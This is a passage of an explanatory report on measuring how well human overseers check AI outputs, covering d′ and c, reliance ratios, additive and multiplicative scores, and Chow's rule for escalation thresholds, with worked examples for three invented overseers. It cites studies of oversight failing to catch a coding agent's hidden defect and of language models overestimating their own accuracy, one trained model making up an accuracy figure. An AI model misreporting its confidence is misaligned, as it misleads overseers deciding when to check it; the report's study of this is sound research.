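*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used d′ and c to test whether people handle automated advice better when they can see the reasons for it. In the experiment, 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. A program recommended one vehicle, and its advice was wrong 25% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

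For half the missions, participants saw a basic display showing how much weight the program gave to factors such as fuel consumption. For the other half, they saw a more transparent display that also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. A careful participant could notice from this display that the program had overlooked something.

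Tatasciore and colleagues count accepting *right* advice as a hit, so their c has the opposite sign from the one used for Ben and Chloe. The table restates their results with overruling wrong advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged.

| | Basic display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overruled (H) | 72% | 73% |
| Right advice overruled (F) | 14% | 9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
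| Criterion (c) | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Sensitivity rose significantly with the transparent display, but participants didn't catch more errors: they overruled about 18 of the 25 wrong recommendations with either display. Sensitivity rose because they overruled fewer of the 75 correct recommendations, about seven instead of ten or eleven. With the transparent display, they were better at recognising good advice and also more inclined to agree.

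Overall accuracy works out at roughly 83% with the basic display and 87% with the transparent one. Neither this increase nor the rise in d′ is enough to show that transparency helps people catch errors, and assuming that it does would be a serious mistake for a system where a miss could kill someone. The transparent display would still be worth having if the main problem was that staff kept rejecting good advice.

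About half the participants also saw a confidence rating for each of the program's recommendations. Recommendations rated "highly confident" were right 90% of the time, and those rated "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time. Seeing the ratings made no overall difference to how well people used the advice, but they overruled 74% of wrong recommendations rated somewhat confident and 64% of those rated highly confident. Their criterion rose from 0.23 for somewhat confident recommendations to 0.53 for highly confident ones, while d′ hardly changed (1.87 and 1.80).

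Participants appear to have changed their readiness to intervene, which was sensible because confident advice was more often right. But the similar averages are weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, because each block of 100 missions had only five wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident" and the researchers used the 0.5/n correction. With those numbers, a participant who accepted every recommendation would get a d′ of 1.0 on the highly confident missions and 0.2 on the others.

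The students were also new to the task and had nothing else to do at the same time. Overseers at work rarely learn straight away whether they were right, so they have less chance to adjust.

### Whether the AI changed the overseer's mind

Neither d′ nor c shows what the overseer would have decided without the AI, so they cannot distinguish between two causes of a miss. The overseer may have had the right answer and dropped it after seeing the AI's, or may have made the same mistake independently. An overseer who dropped the right answer needs more confidence in their own judgment, while one who made the same mistake needs to know more about the subject.

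To tell these apart, researchers ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's, and then ask for a final decision. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out two ratios for such data, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed earlier:

*relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right*

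*relative self-reliance = own answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong*

A third ratio, accuracy under initial disagreement, covers both situations. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) define it in *Under what influence* as the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct final decision.

Suppose Ben had written down his own answer to each of the 200 cases before seeing the AI's. The first answers below are invented, but they fit the results he already has.

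| Ben's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What Ben did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 150 | Accepted the AI's answer in all 150 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched in 18, kept his own in 12 (false overrides) |
| Right | Wrong | 16 | Kept his own in 14, switched in 2 (misses) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Accepted the AI's answer in all 4 (misses) |

- Relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.60.
- Relative self-reliance is 14/16 = 0.88.
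- Accuracy under initial disagreement is (18 + 14)/(30 + 16) = 32/46 = 0.70.

Ben gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only twice. In the other four misses, he had made the same mistake himself, so warning him not to trust the AI too much wouldn't have helped. His bigger weakness was keeping a wrong answer in 12 of the 30 cases where the AI could have corrected him. We can also use his first answers to judge synergy. Ben alone would have been right in 166 cases (83%) and the AI alone in 180 (90%), while together they got 182 right (91%).

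The first two ratios have to be read together, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer gets a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who never switches gets the reverse. Accuracy under initial disagreement avoids this problem but, like ordinary accuracy, depends heavily on the AI. If Ben had sided with the AI in all 46 disagreements, he would have been right in 30 of them and scored 0.65, not far below the 0.70 he got by using his judgment.

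All three ratios also discard the cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. For Ben, that is 154 out of 200, and his relative self-reliance is calculated from only 16 cases. A simple agreement rate includes the matching cases, but it can't show whether the AI made any difference in them. Campagner and colleagues analysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely between studies.

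Low relative AI reliance can come from overconfidence. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes helped this group rely on the AI more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves did worse after it. An employer who looked only at the staff average could miss both effects.

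### Asking for the overseer's own answer first

Most researchers who study appropriate reliance ask people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. This was true of 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers agree less on what to calculate afterwards.

| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
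| Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |

Over-reliance corresponds to misses and under-reliance to false overrides. More studies measure over-reliance than under-reliance, which is risky because a design that just makes people more suspicious will reduce misses and look like a success. The counts probably overstate how common the more careful measures are, since Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Participants were laypeople in 20 of the 22 studies, so there is little evidence on how professionals score.

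Asking for a first answer takes time and may change how people work, perhaps even making them better overseers by forcing them to think before they see the AI's suggestion. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, then made it less accurate as the experiment went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

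Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Giving an answer first didn't prevent the decline. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, but each group had 24 people, so this difference needs confirming. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

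The first answers worked well as a measure of reliance, though. Their accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so the participants hadn't simply become tired or met harder recordings. In the last three blocks, the first answers were more accurate than the final ones, so the participants would have done better without the AI. The final answers alone couldn't have shown this. An organisation that doesn't have time to collect first answers on every case could collect them on a sample, and calculate d′ and c for all cases with a known right answer.

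## Combining the parts into one number

Sensitivity, criterion and the reliance ratios show how Ben and Chloe differ. A manager choosing between their ways of working also needs to know which one gives better results overall. That requires a composite score, a single number computed from several measures.

Human oversight has no standard composite score, and experiments usually report each measure separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, lists separate results for hit rate, correct-rejection rate, decision time and a workload rating from the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* does the same with accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability. The additive and multiplicative scores for Ana, Ben and Chloe below were therefore constructed for this report. They combine familiar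 components but have no track record as measures of oversight.

### An additive score

The simplest composite gives one point for each correct call and takes points away for errors and needless escalations:

*S = (C − aM − bD) / N*

Here C is the number of correct calls, M the number of misclassifications (misses and false overrides together), D the number of needless delegations and N the number of cases. The weights a and b are the points lost for each misclassification and each needless delegation. How to choose them is a separate question. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the results are:

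| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls (C) | 180 | 182 | 152 |
| Misclassifications (M) | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Needless escalations (D) | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Points (C − M − 0.5D) | 160 | 164 | 126 |
| **Additive score (S)** | **0.80** | **0.82** | **0.63** |

Needless escalations have a weight of 0.5, but each one leaves Chloe 1.5 points worse off, because she also misses the point she would have earned by accepting the right output. Likewise, a misclassification leaves an overseer 2 points worse off than a correct call.

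An overseer can therefore make up for three extra misses by avoiding four needless escalations, since the three misses together are worth six points and so are the four escalations. Any additive score allows such offsetting. It may be acceptable when errors are easy to fix, but a hospital is unlikely to accept three missed bleeds in exchange for four fewer calls to a senior radiologist.

Machine-learning researchers have used similar formulas to train AI systems. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) give a human-AI team one point for a correct final decision and deduct β points for a wrong one. The team also loses λ points for the person's effort if the person solves the case instead of accepting the AI's answer. The researchers trained models to maximise the team's expected points. They assumed that the person always solves cases correctly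 and that each case the person solves loses the team half a point. On one synthetic dataset, the team's expected score with a simple model rose from 0.52 to more than 0.60, even though the model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%. The score rose because the person could accept more of the model's answers without checking.

This formula works badly as a score for an overseer. Ben decides every case himself, so with β = 1 and λ = 0.5 he would lose half a point on each of the 200 cases, and his average would fall from 0.82 to 0.32. Ana's would stay at 0.80. Penalising effort makes sense for a designer who wants to save people's time, but an employer who used this formula would penalise Ben for the checking he is paid to do. The same problem rules out the "Agentic Oversight Index" in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), which rates AI agents. It subtracts a penalty for human involvement, so more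 oversight always lowers the score.

Penalising delegation also has a precedent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes a method for training an AI to decide which cases to pass to a person. Each case passed on adds a fixed penalty to the AI's loss, plus one more unit if the person gets it wrong. The term bD differs in penalising only needless delegations.

### Rescaling against accepting everything

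Ana's score of 0.80 looks respectable for someone who did no checking. All of it comes from the AI. To remove the AI's contribution, compare each score with that of someone who accepts every output:

*rescaled score = (S − S_accept) / (1 − S_accept)*

In this example S_accept is 0.80, the same as Ana's score. A rescaled score of 0 means the overseer added nothing to what the AI would have achieved alone, and 1 means every call was correct. A negative score means that, by the chosen weights, the organisation would have done better to use the AI's outputs unchanged. Ana's rescaled score is 0, Ben's is 0.10 and Chloe's is −0.85.

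With these weights, the rescaled score simplifies to

*(errors caught − false overrides − 0.75 × needless escalations) ÷ wrong outputs*

where the errors caught include those the overseer escalated. The 0.75 is the ratio of the 1.5 points lost on a needless escalation to the 2 points lost on a misclassification. For Ben, this is (14 − 12)/20 = 0.10. He caught 14 errors but introduced 12, so he achieved only a tenth of the possible improvement. For Chloe, it is (18 − 2 − 33)/20 = −0.85.

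Rescaling doesn't change the order of the three, because they all checked the same cases. It helps when the AI changes. A better model raises both the additive score and accuracy, even for someone who accepts everything, but that person's rescaled score stays at 0.

Statisticians call this kind of adjustment normalisation. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, sets out nine ways to do it. One common method, min-max, gives 0 to the lowest performer and 1 to the highest. It would convert the additive scores to 0 for Chloe, 1 for Ben and 0.89 for Ana. Ana would get nearly full marks for approving everything because Chloe's score was so low. Her result could also change whenever someone joined or left the team.

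Another method in the handbook measures the distance from a fixed reference, such as a target. The score someone would get by accepting every output is a good reference for oversight because it doesn't depend on who else is being scored. Anyone who knows how many outputs were wrong can calculate it.

The rescaled score still depends on how common errors are. Suppose Ben always flags 70% of wrong outputs and 6.7% of right ones. His rescaled score is 0.10 when 10% of outputs are wrong, but with the same skill he would score 0.63 if half of them were wrong and −0.57 if only 5% were. When errors are rare, he has fewer to catch and more right outputs to flag by mistake. The score is therefore useful for deciding whether Ben should check a particular AI tool, but it isn't a fair way to compare him with a colleague whose cases contain a different share of errors.

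### How much credit an escalation deserves

Chloe's score of −0.85 may seem harsh for someone who got only four cases wrong. The score depends almost entirely on how it treats her 60 escalations. Her share of correct calls is 68% if no escalations count as correct, 76% if only the 16 escalations of wrong outputs count, and 98% if all 60 count.

Researchers who evaluate AI systems must also decide how to score a model when it passes a case to a person. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), counts appropriate deferral as correct and treats confident wrong answers as the only true failures. Standard measures score confident and uncertain wrong answers the same, which the paper argues encourages overconfident AI.

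The paper compares how well six leading models decide which studies are relevant to medical and scientific reviews, using 2,729 studies from five reviews. The usual standard favours finding as many relevant studies as possible. The model that came first by that standard was among the weakest once confident errors counted against it. It had found so many relevant studies by confidently including too many studies overall, and it almost never deferred. The model whose confidence best matched its accuracy came first on every measure that took deferring into account, and the order stayed the same wherever the researchers set the confidence threshold.

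Applying this approach to people instead of AI systems changes the incentives, because deferring saves effort for an overseer but not for a model. If only confident errors counted as failures, Chloe could save effort and get a perfect score by escalating everything.

The same problem arises when evaluating AI systems. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* points out that if an evaluation leaves out the doctors who receive a medical AI's uncertain cases, the AI appears to do best by abstaining every time. When the evaluation includes the doctors' performance, there is a clear best abstention rate, which depends on how good the doctors are.

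People are also harder to test at different thresholds. A researcher who has a model's confidence in each answer can recalculate the results for any cut-off, but Chloe's records show only which cases she escalated. Confidence ratings from her would allow the same recalculation only if she gave them honestly. A score for people therefore needs to penalize needless escalation, even if a score for AI systems does not.

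### A multiplicative score

Chloe does much better when the parts are multiplied. One such score is

*detection rate × (1 − false-override rate) × (1 − needless-escalation rate)*

The detection rate is the same as the hit rate (H), and the other two rates are shares of the 180 right outputs.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 − false-override rate | 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
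| 1 − needless-escalation rate | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| **Multiplicative score** | **0** | **0.65** | **0.67** |

Chloe moves from last place to first, although her lead over Ben is tiny. If he had caught one more error, he would have scored 0.70 and overtaken her.

Multiplying the parts makes it harder to offset a weakness in one with strength in another. The OECD illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other with 6 on all four. Both average 6, but the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four values multiplied together, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. The first country also gains more from improving a weak indicator. Raising one of its 1s to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while the second country gains only 4% from raising a 6 to 7.

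Multiplying the parts gives a score of 0 whenever any part is 0. Ana gets 0 because she caught nothing, despite her perfect record on the other two parts. An overseer who overrules every output or escalates every case also gets 0. This makes multiplication attractive for exposing people who follow a blanket rule instead of looking at the cases.

The product doesn't reveal guessing, however. An overseer who flips a coin to accept or overrule each output would score about 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, well above Ana's 0, despite leaving about 100 of the 200 cases wrong, compared with Ana's 20. The additive score ranks them correctly, at about 0 for the coin-flipper and 0.80 for Ana.

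The coin does so well because multiplying rates introduces weights that nobody chose. One extra catch would raise Ben's multiplicative score by 0.047, since there are only 20 errors to catch. One fewer false override would raise it by 0.004, since there are 180 right outputs. A catch therefore adds 12 times as much to his multiplicative score as an avoided false override, while the additive score counts them equally. A ratio of 12 might suit a hospital that fears missed bleeds, but only by coincidence.

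At least one company already offers a multiplicative score. Varyon's *Framework Spec* (2026) describes "Mandate", a score from 0 to 100 for human control over AI agents, and lists regulators and insurers among its target buyers. It multiplies five factors:

- how reliably the system carries out human overrides
- how quickly people can intervene before an action becomes irreversible
- how much of the chain of AI agents they can see
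- how attentive they are
- how well they choose which cases to escalate

In Varyon's example, a customer-service agent has factors of 0.95, 0.93, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.88. Multiplying them gives a score of 42, which Varyon labels "High Risk", although no single factor is below 0.67. The score is low partly because each factor below 1 reduces the product, and even five factors of 0.9 would give only 59. A pass mark for a multiplicative score therefore has to account for the number of factors.

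Mandate rates an organisation's whole arrangement for oversight and would be a poor fit for rating an individual. It measures escalation with an F1 score, which combines the share of escalations that were necessary with the share of necessary escalations that the overseer made. If every wrong output counts as needing escalation, Chloe's F1 is 0.40. Ben's is 0 because he never escalates, and since the parts are multiplied, his whole score would also be 0 despite the 14 errors he caught himself. Multiplying is appropriate only if a zero on any one part makes the rest worthless. The specification gives no validation data for the score.

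### Minimum standards for each part

If some failures are unacceptable however good the rest of the work is, an organisation can set a minimum standard for each part. It might require a detection rate of at least 0.60, a false-override rate of at most 0.10 and a needless-escalation rate of at most 0.20. Ana fails on detection and Chloe fails on needless escalation, with a rate of 0.24, so only Ben passes. The organisation could then use a composite score to compare the people who meet all three standards.

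This shows why someone failed. Ana needs to start checking, and Chloe needs to decide more cases herself. With a single pass mark of, say, 0.75 on the additive score, Ana would have passed.

Fixed limits can be unfair when there are few cases. Suppose the standard for detection were 0.70 and an overseer's long-run rate were exactly that. In a test with 20 wrong outputs, this person would catch fewer than 14, and so fail, about 39% of the time. An organisation can reduce the problem by planting more errors in the test or by retesting anyone who fails narrowly.

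The OECD handbook recommends considering methods that don't allow offsetting when several goals are equally important. The one it describes in most detail ranks countries by comparing them in pairs and counting the indicators on which each is ahead. This method works badly for the three overseers. If detection, false overrides and needless escalations count equally, Ana beats Chloe by two measures to one, Chloe beats Ben by two to one, and Ana and Ben are level. Ana ranks first because she never intervenes, so she can't make a false override or a needless escalation. Minimum standards avoid this result because each person has to be good enough at catching errors, however well they do on the other two measures.

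### One number or a profile

Many researchers would prefer not to combine the measures. The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary figure is meaningful and gets attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop once they had a good set of indicators. The non-aggregators object mainly that the weights are arbitrary.

In practice, some recent work on AI oversight keeps its measures separate rather than combining them into one number. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, reports a profile of the reliability, oversight burden and operating cost of a given human-AI setup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is and whether the system recovers. *From Accuracy to Readiness* groups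 its measures into outcomes, reliance, safety signals and learning over time.

A profile of separate scores can reveal trade-offs that a total would hide. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a chatbot or a dashboard to interpret factory data. The chatbot reduced perceived workload overall, but neither tool had a consistent advantage in accuracy. A score combining accuracy and workload could have made the chatbot look like the better tool for decisions, when the main difference was that it felt easier to use.

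*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) concludes that activity, confidence and final correctness are each insufficient to show whether someone is really overseeing an agent. In the study, 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed much the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

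That is a good argument against relying on one convenient measure, but a weaker one against a composite, which can include several. It does show that adding more measures won't necessarily improve the total. If a composite gave points for running tests or feeling confident, these participants would have earned them without noticing the defect. Such measures are better kept in the profile, where they can help explain a low detection rate.

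The best reply to those who oppose a single score is that somebody usually has to make a decision. A manager with profiles of Ben and Chloe must still judge whether Chloe's four extra catches are worth her 44 needless escalations. Without a formula, the manager will weigh them by intuition, perhaps differently for each employee. With a formula, the weights are at least the same for everyone, and people can object to them.

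Evaluators can also check how arbitrary the result is by trying other reasonable formulas. The OECD did this with an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, using five weighting methods. Finland came first or joint first every time, so its rank reflected the country's performance rather than the choice of method. South Korea ranked anywhere from second to sixth, depending on the method.

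Ben scores higher than Ana under both addition and multiplication. Chloe ranks last of the three overseers under one method and first under the other, so a manager shouldn't reward or discipline her based on either number. Her rank depends on the value of her escalations, which the organisation has to settle by looking at the resources they use and what they prevent.

Publishing the combined number together with its parts answers much of the objection to combining them. The OECD, which also publishes composite indices, accepts that people often misinterpret such indices because it isn't clear how they were produced. To avoid this with an oversight score, the publisher needs to add only a few figures: the counts of misses, false overrides and needless escalations, the number of wrong and right outputs, and the weights. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can then recalculate the score.

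## Setting the weights for errors and delegation

Whether Ben or Chloe comes first depends on *a*, the points an overseer loses for each misclassification. If *b*, the points lost for each needless escalation, stays at 0.5, raising *a* from 1 to 5 moves Chloe from last place to first.

| *a* | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | **0.64** | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | **0.55** |
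| 10 | −0.10 | 0.01 | **0.45** |

All three did the same work in every row. Ben and Chloe tie when their points are equal:

*182 − 18a = 152 − 4a − 44b*

*a = (30 + 44b) / 14*

With *b* = 0.5, the tie comes when *a* is about 3.7. It would come at 2.1 if needless escalations lost no points (*b* = 0) and at 5.3 if they lost a full point (*b* = 1). Ana can't come first at any positive value of *a*, because Ben has more correct calls and fewer misclassifications.

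Compared with a correct call, a misclassification lowers an overseer's score by 1 + *a* points and a needless escalation lowers it by 1 + *b*. Chloe has 14 fewer misclassifications than Ben and 44 more needless escalations, so they tie when one misclassification counts as much as 44/14, or about 3.1, needless escalations, and she ranks above him when it counts for more. One misclassification counts as much as 1.3 needless escalations when *a* is 1 and four when *a* is 5. A manager who would accept four needless reviews to prevent one wrong decision should prefer Chloe's way of working, and one who would accept only two should prefer Ben's.

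### What the weights encourage overseers to do

The weights also affect how people behave if they know about them and want a good score. Suppose Chloe thinks an output has probability *q* of being wrong and is deciding whether to accept or escalate it.

- If she accepts, she gains a point when the AI is right and loses *a* when it is wrong, so she can expect (1 − *q*) − *aq* points.
- If she escalates, she gains a point when the AI is wrong and loses *b* when it is right, so she can expect *q* − *b*(1 − *q*) points.

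Escalating is better when

*q > (1 + b) / (2 + a + b)*

With *b* = 0.5, this threshold is 0.43 for *a* = 1 and 0.20 for *a* = 5. Setting *a* = 1 therefore encourages Chloe to accept a scan reading that she thinks has a 40% chance of being wrong, which few hospitals would want.

An organisation can avoid this by choosing the threshold first and then calculating *a* from it. If it wants overseers to escalate whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, and keeps *b* at 0.5, then *a* has to be 12.5.

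Researchers who test AI systems use the same reasoning to discourage guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests AI tools that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts four points for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. To score well, a tool should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in the instructions. It would be sensible to do the same for human overseers, since "escalate if you see at least a one-in-five chance of error" is easier to follow than "*a* = 5".

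The additive score has a flaw that no choice of threshold fixes. Overruling and escalating both earn a point if the AI is wrong, but if it is right, overruling loses *a* points and escalating loses only *b*. Whenever *b* is smaller than *a*, an overseer does at least as well by escalating as by overruling, even when almost certain that the AI is wrong. Ben overruled 26 outputs. Had he escalated all of them, his score with *a* = 1 would have risen from 0.82 to 0.85 without his spotting any more errors. The score deducts nothing for justified escalations, although they take up as much of the senior reviewer's time as needless ones.

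### Chow's rule

Using real costs removes this flaw. Let *r* be the cost of a review and *c* the cost of an error, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Accepting an output then has an expected cost of *q* × *c*, and escalating it costs *r* whether or not the AI was right. Escalating is cheaper when

*q > r / c*

For example, if a senior clerk's review of an invoice costs £10 and wrongly paying one costs £50, overseers should escalate when the chance of error is above 20%. If a wrong payment costs £100, the threshold falls to 10%.

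This is a version of Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for machines that could decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no cases. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. An overseer with the same penalties would accept outputs with less than a 20% chance of being wrong, overrule those with more than an 80% chance, and escalate the rest. Once the penalty for a review reaches half the penalty for an error, the overseer has no reason to escalate, because even a random guess has an expected penalty no higher than that of a review.

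The threshold has to change with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it an economic quantity and argues that a system whose threshold can't change is badly built. The penalty for declining can also differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A review that delays an emergency scan may do far more harm than one that delays a routine scan, so a single threshold for a whole department is a simplification.

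Real costs also change the comparison between Ben and Chloe slightly. Ben's work leaves 18 errors, while Chloe's leaves four but uses 60 reviews, including the 16 that were justified. Her approach is cheaper if an error costs more than about 4.3 reviews (60 reviews divided by 14 fewer errors).

### Knowing the rule and applying it

Chow's rule requires knowing *q*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows such probabilities exactly in practice. In the image-classification experiments described earlier, people were poor judges of which cases they would get wrong.

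In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an AI agent that makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and either acts or escalates to a person. The best threshold for acting is 1 − *r*/*c*, which is Chow's rule again. They also prove that the expected loss increases with the size of any constant bias in the agent's estimate. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points behaves as if its threshold were ten points too low.

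They tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Most prompts included a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received loans. This let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Two other models escalated so often that their estimates exceeded 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Without the hint, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

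Two models were then told that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

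Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, including on a type of decision that wasn't in the training. But without the accuracy hint, the trained model got only about 84% right on the two sets of decisions where the researchers tested this. It made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and people may respond differently than models do when told the weights. Still, the results suggest that publishing the weights won't be enough. Overseers also need feedback on how often the AI is wrong in different kinds of case. Otherwise they will misjudge how likely it is to be wrong, even if they apply the right threshold.

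### When the senior reviewer is also wrong

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the person's answer as the truth. A real senior reviewer makes mistakes, and those mistakes add to the cost of escalating. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a common way to account for this, which is to add the expert's own errors to the fee for consulting them. If the reviewer has a probability *e* of getting the case wrong, escalating is cheaper than accepting when

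*q > r / c + e*

Suppose the penalty for a review is a tenth of the penalty for an error. A perfect reviewer should then get every case where the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer would be wrong 15% of the time, that threshold rises to 25%.

A senior reviewer only as good as Ben would miss about five of the errors Chloe escalated and overrule about three right outputs. Chloe's approach would then leave about 12 errors instead of four. It would score better than Ben's only if an error counted as much as more than about 9.6 reviews, over twice the figure for a perfect reviewer. The senior reviewer might do even worse than this, because escalated cases are probably harder than average.

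The relevant probability is the reviewer's chance of being wrong on this particular case, which is hard to know. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that decide whether a model or a person should handle each case. If reviews are free, the best rule is to choose the person only when they are more likely than the model to be right, so the system has to know where each of them is better. The researchers prove that knowing this gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and that some mistakes are unavoidable if the person relies on information the system can't observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. A human overseer may be better able to judge who is more likely to be right, if she knows what her senior colleague knows.

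Reviewers can also make confident outputs worse. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people saw an AI's estimate and judged whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, people were significantly less accurate than if they had followed it, mostly because they relied too much on their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people only the uncertain ones.

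The participants had no special training, so expert reviewers might do better. But the value of a second opinion also depends on the AI, which in this experiment was GPT-4o. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate on this task than the AI alone. An escalation threshold set for an older model may therefore waste reviewers' time once a newer one replaces it.

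### Separate weights for misses and false overrides

So far, every misclassification has had the same weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy also weights all errors equally. They point out that in prostate cancer screening, this would mean treating the erectile dysfunction caused by an unnecessary treatment as half as bad as a death.

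Giving misses and false overrides separate weights changes the ranking again. Needless escalations still lose 0.5 points in this table.

| Points lost per miss | Points lost per false override | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.46 | **0.55** |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | **0.70** | 0.59 |
| 1 | 5 | **0.80** | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Each of the three ranks first under some choice of weights. Ben does well when misses are serious and false overrides are minor, because 12 of his 18 misclassifications are false overrides. Ana ranks first when false overrides are the more serious error, because she never makes one. They might be more serious for a tool that approves emergency payments, where stopping a valid payment could leave someone without food, while staff can recover a wrong payment later.

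Separate weights also affect when to overrule. With one weight for both errors, an overseer who can't escalate should overrule when the AI is more likely wrong than right, however large that weight is. With five points for a miss and one for a false override, the threshold falls to 25%. Raising a single weight therefore makes people escalate more but doesn't make them more willing to overrule.

The share of wrong outputs in a test also affects the scores. Suppose Ben and Chloe took a test in which half the outputs were wrong, and flagged right and wrong outputs at their usual rates. Even if every misclassification counted one point, Chloe would score 0.71 and Ben 0.63, the reverse of their order on live work. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction for medical AI that would also work here, which is reweighting the test cases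 to match the mix in real use. If 10% of live outputs are wrong, each wrong output in the test counts 0.2 times and each right one 1.8 times. This restores the original scores, provided that people flag at the same rates in both settings.

### When reviewers are short of time

Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer is always available and that each review carries a fixed penalty. If the senior reviewer can take only 20 of Chloe's 200 cases, she can't escalate everything above the threshold. She should pick the 20 where a review would help most, which will usually mean a higher threshold than the penalties for errors and reviews alone would give.

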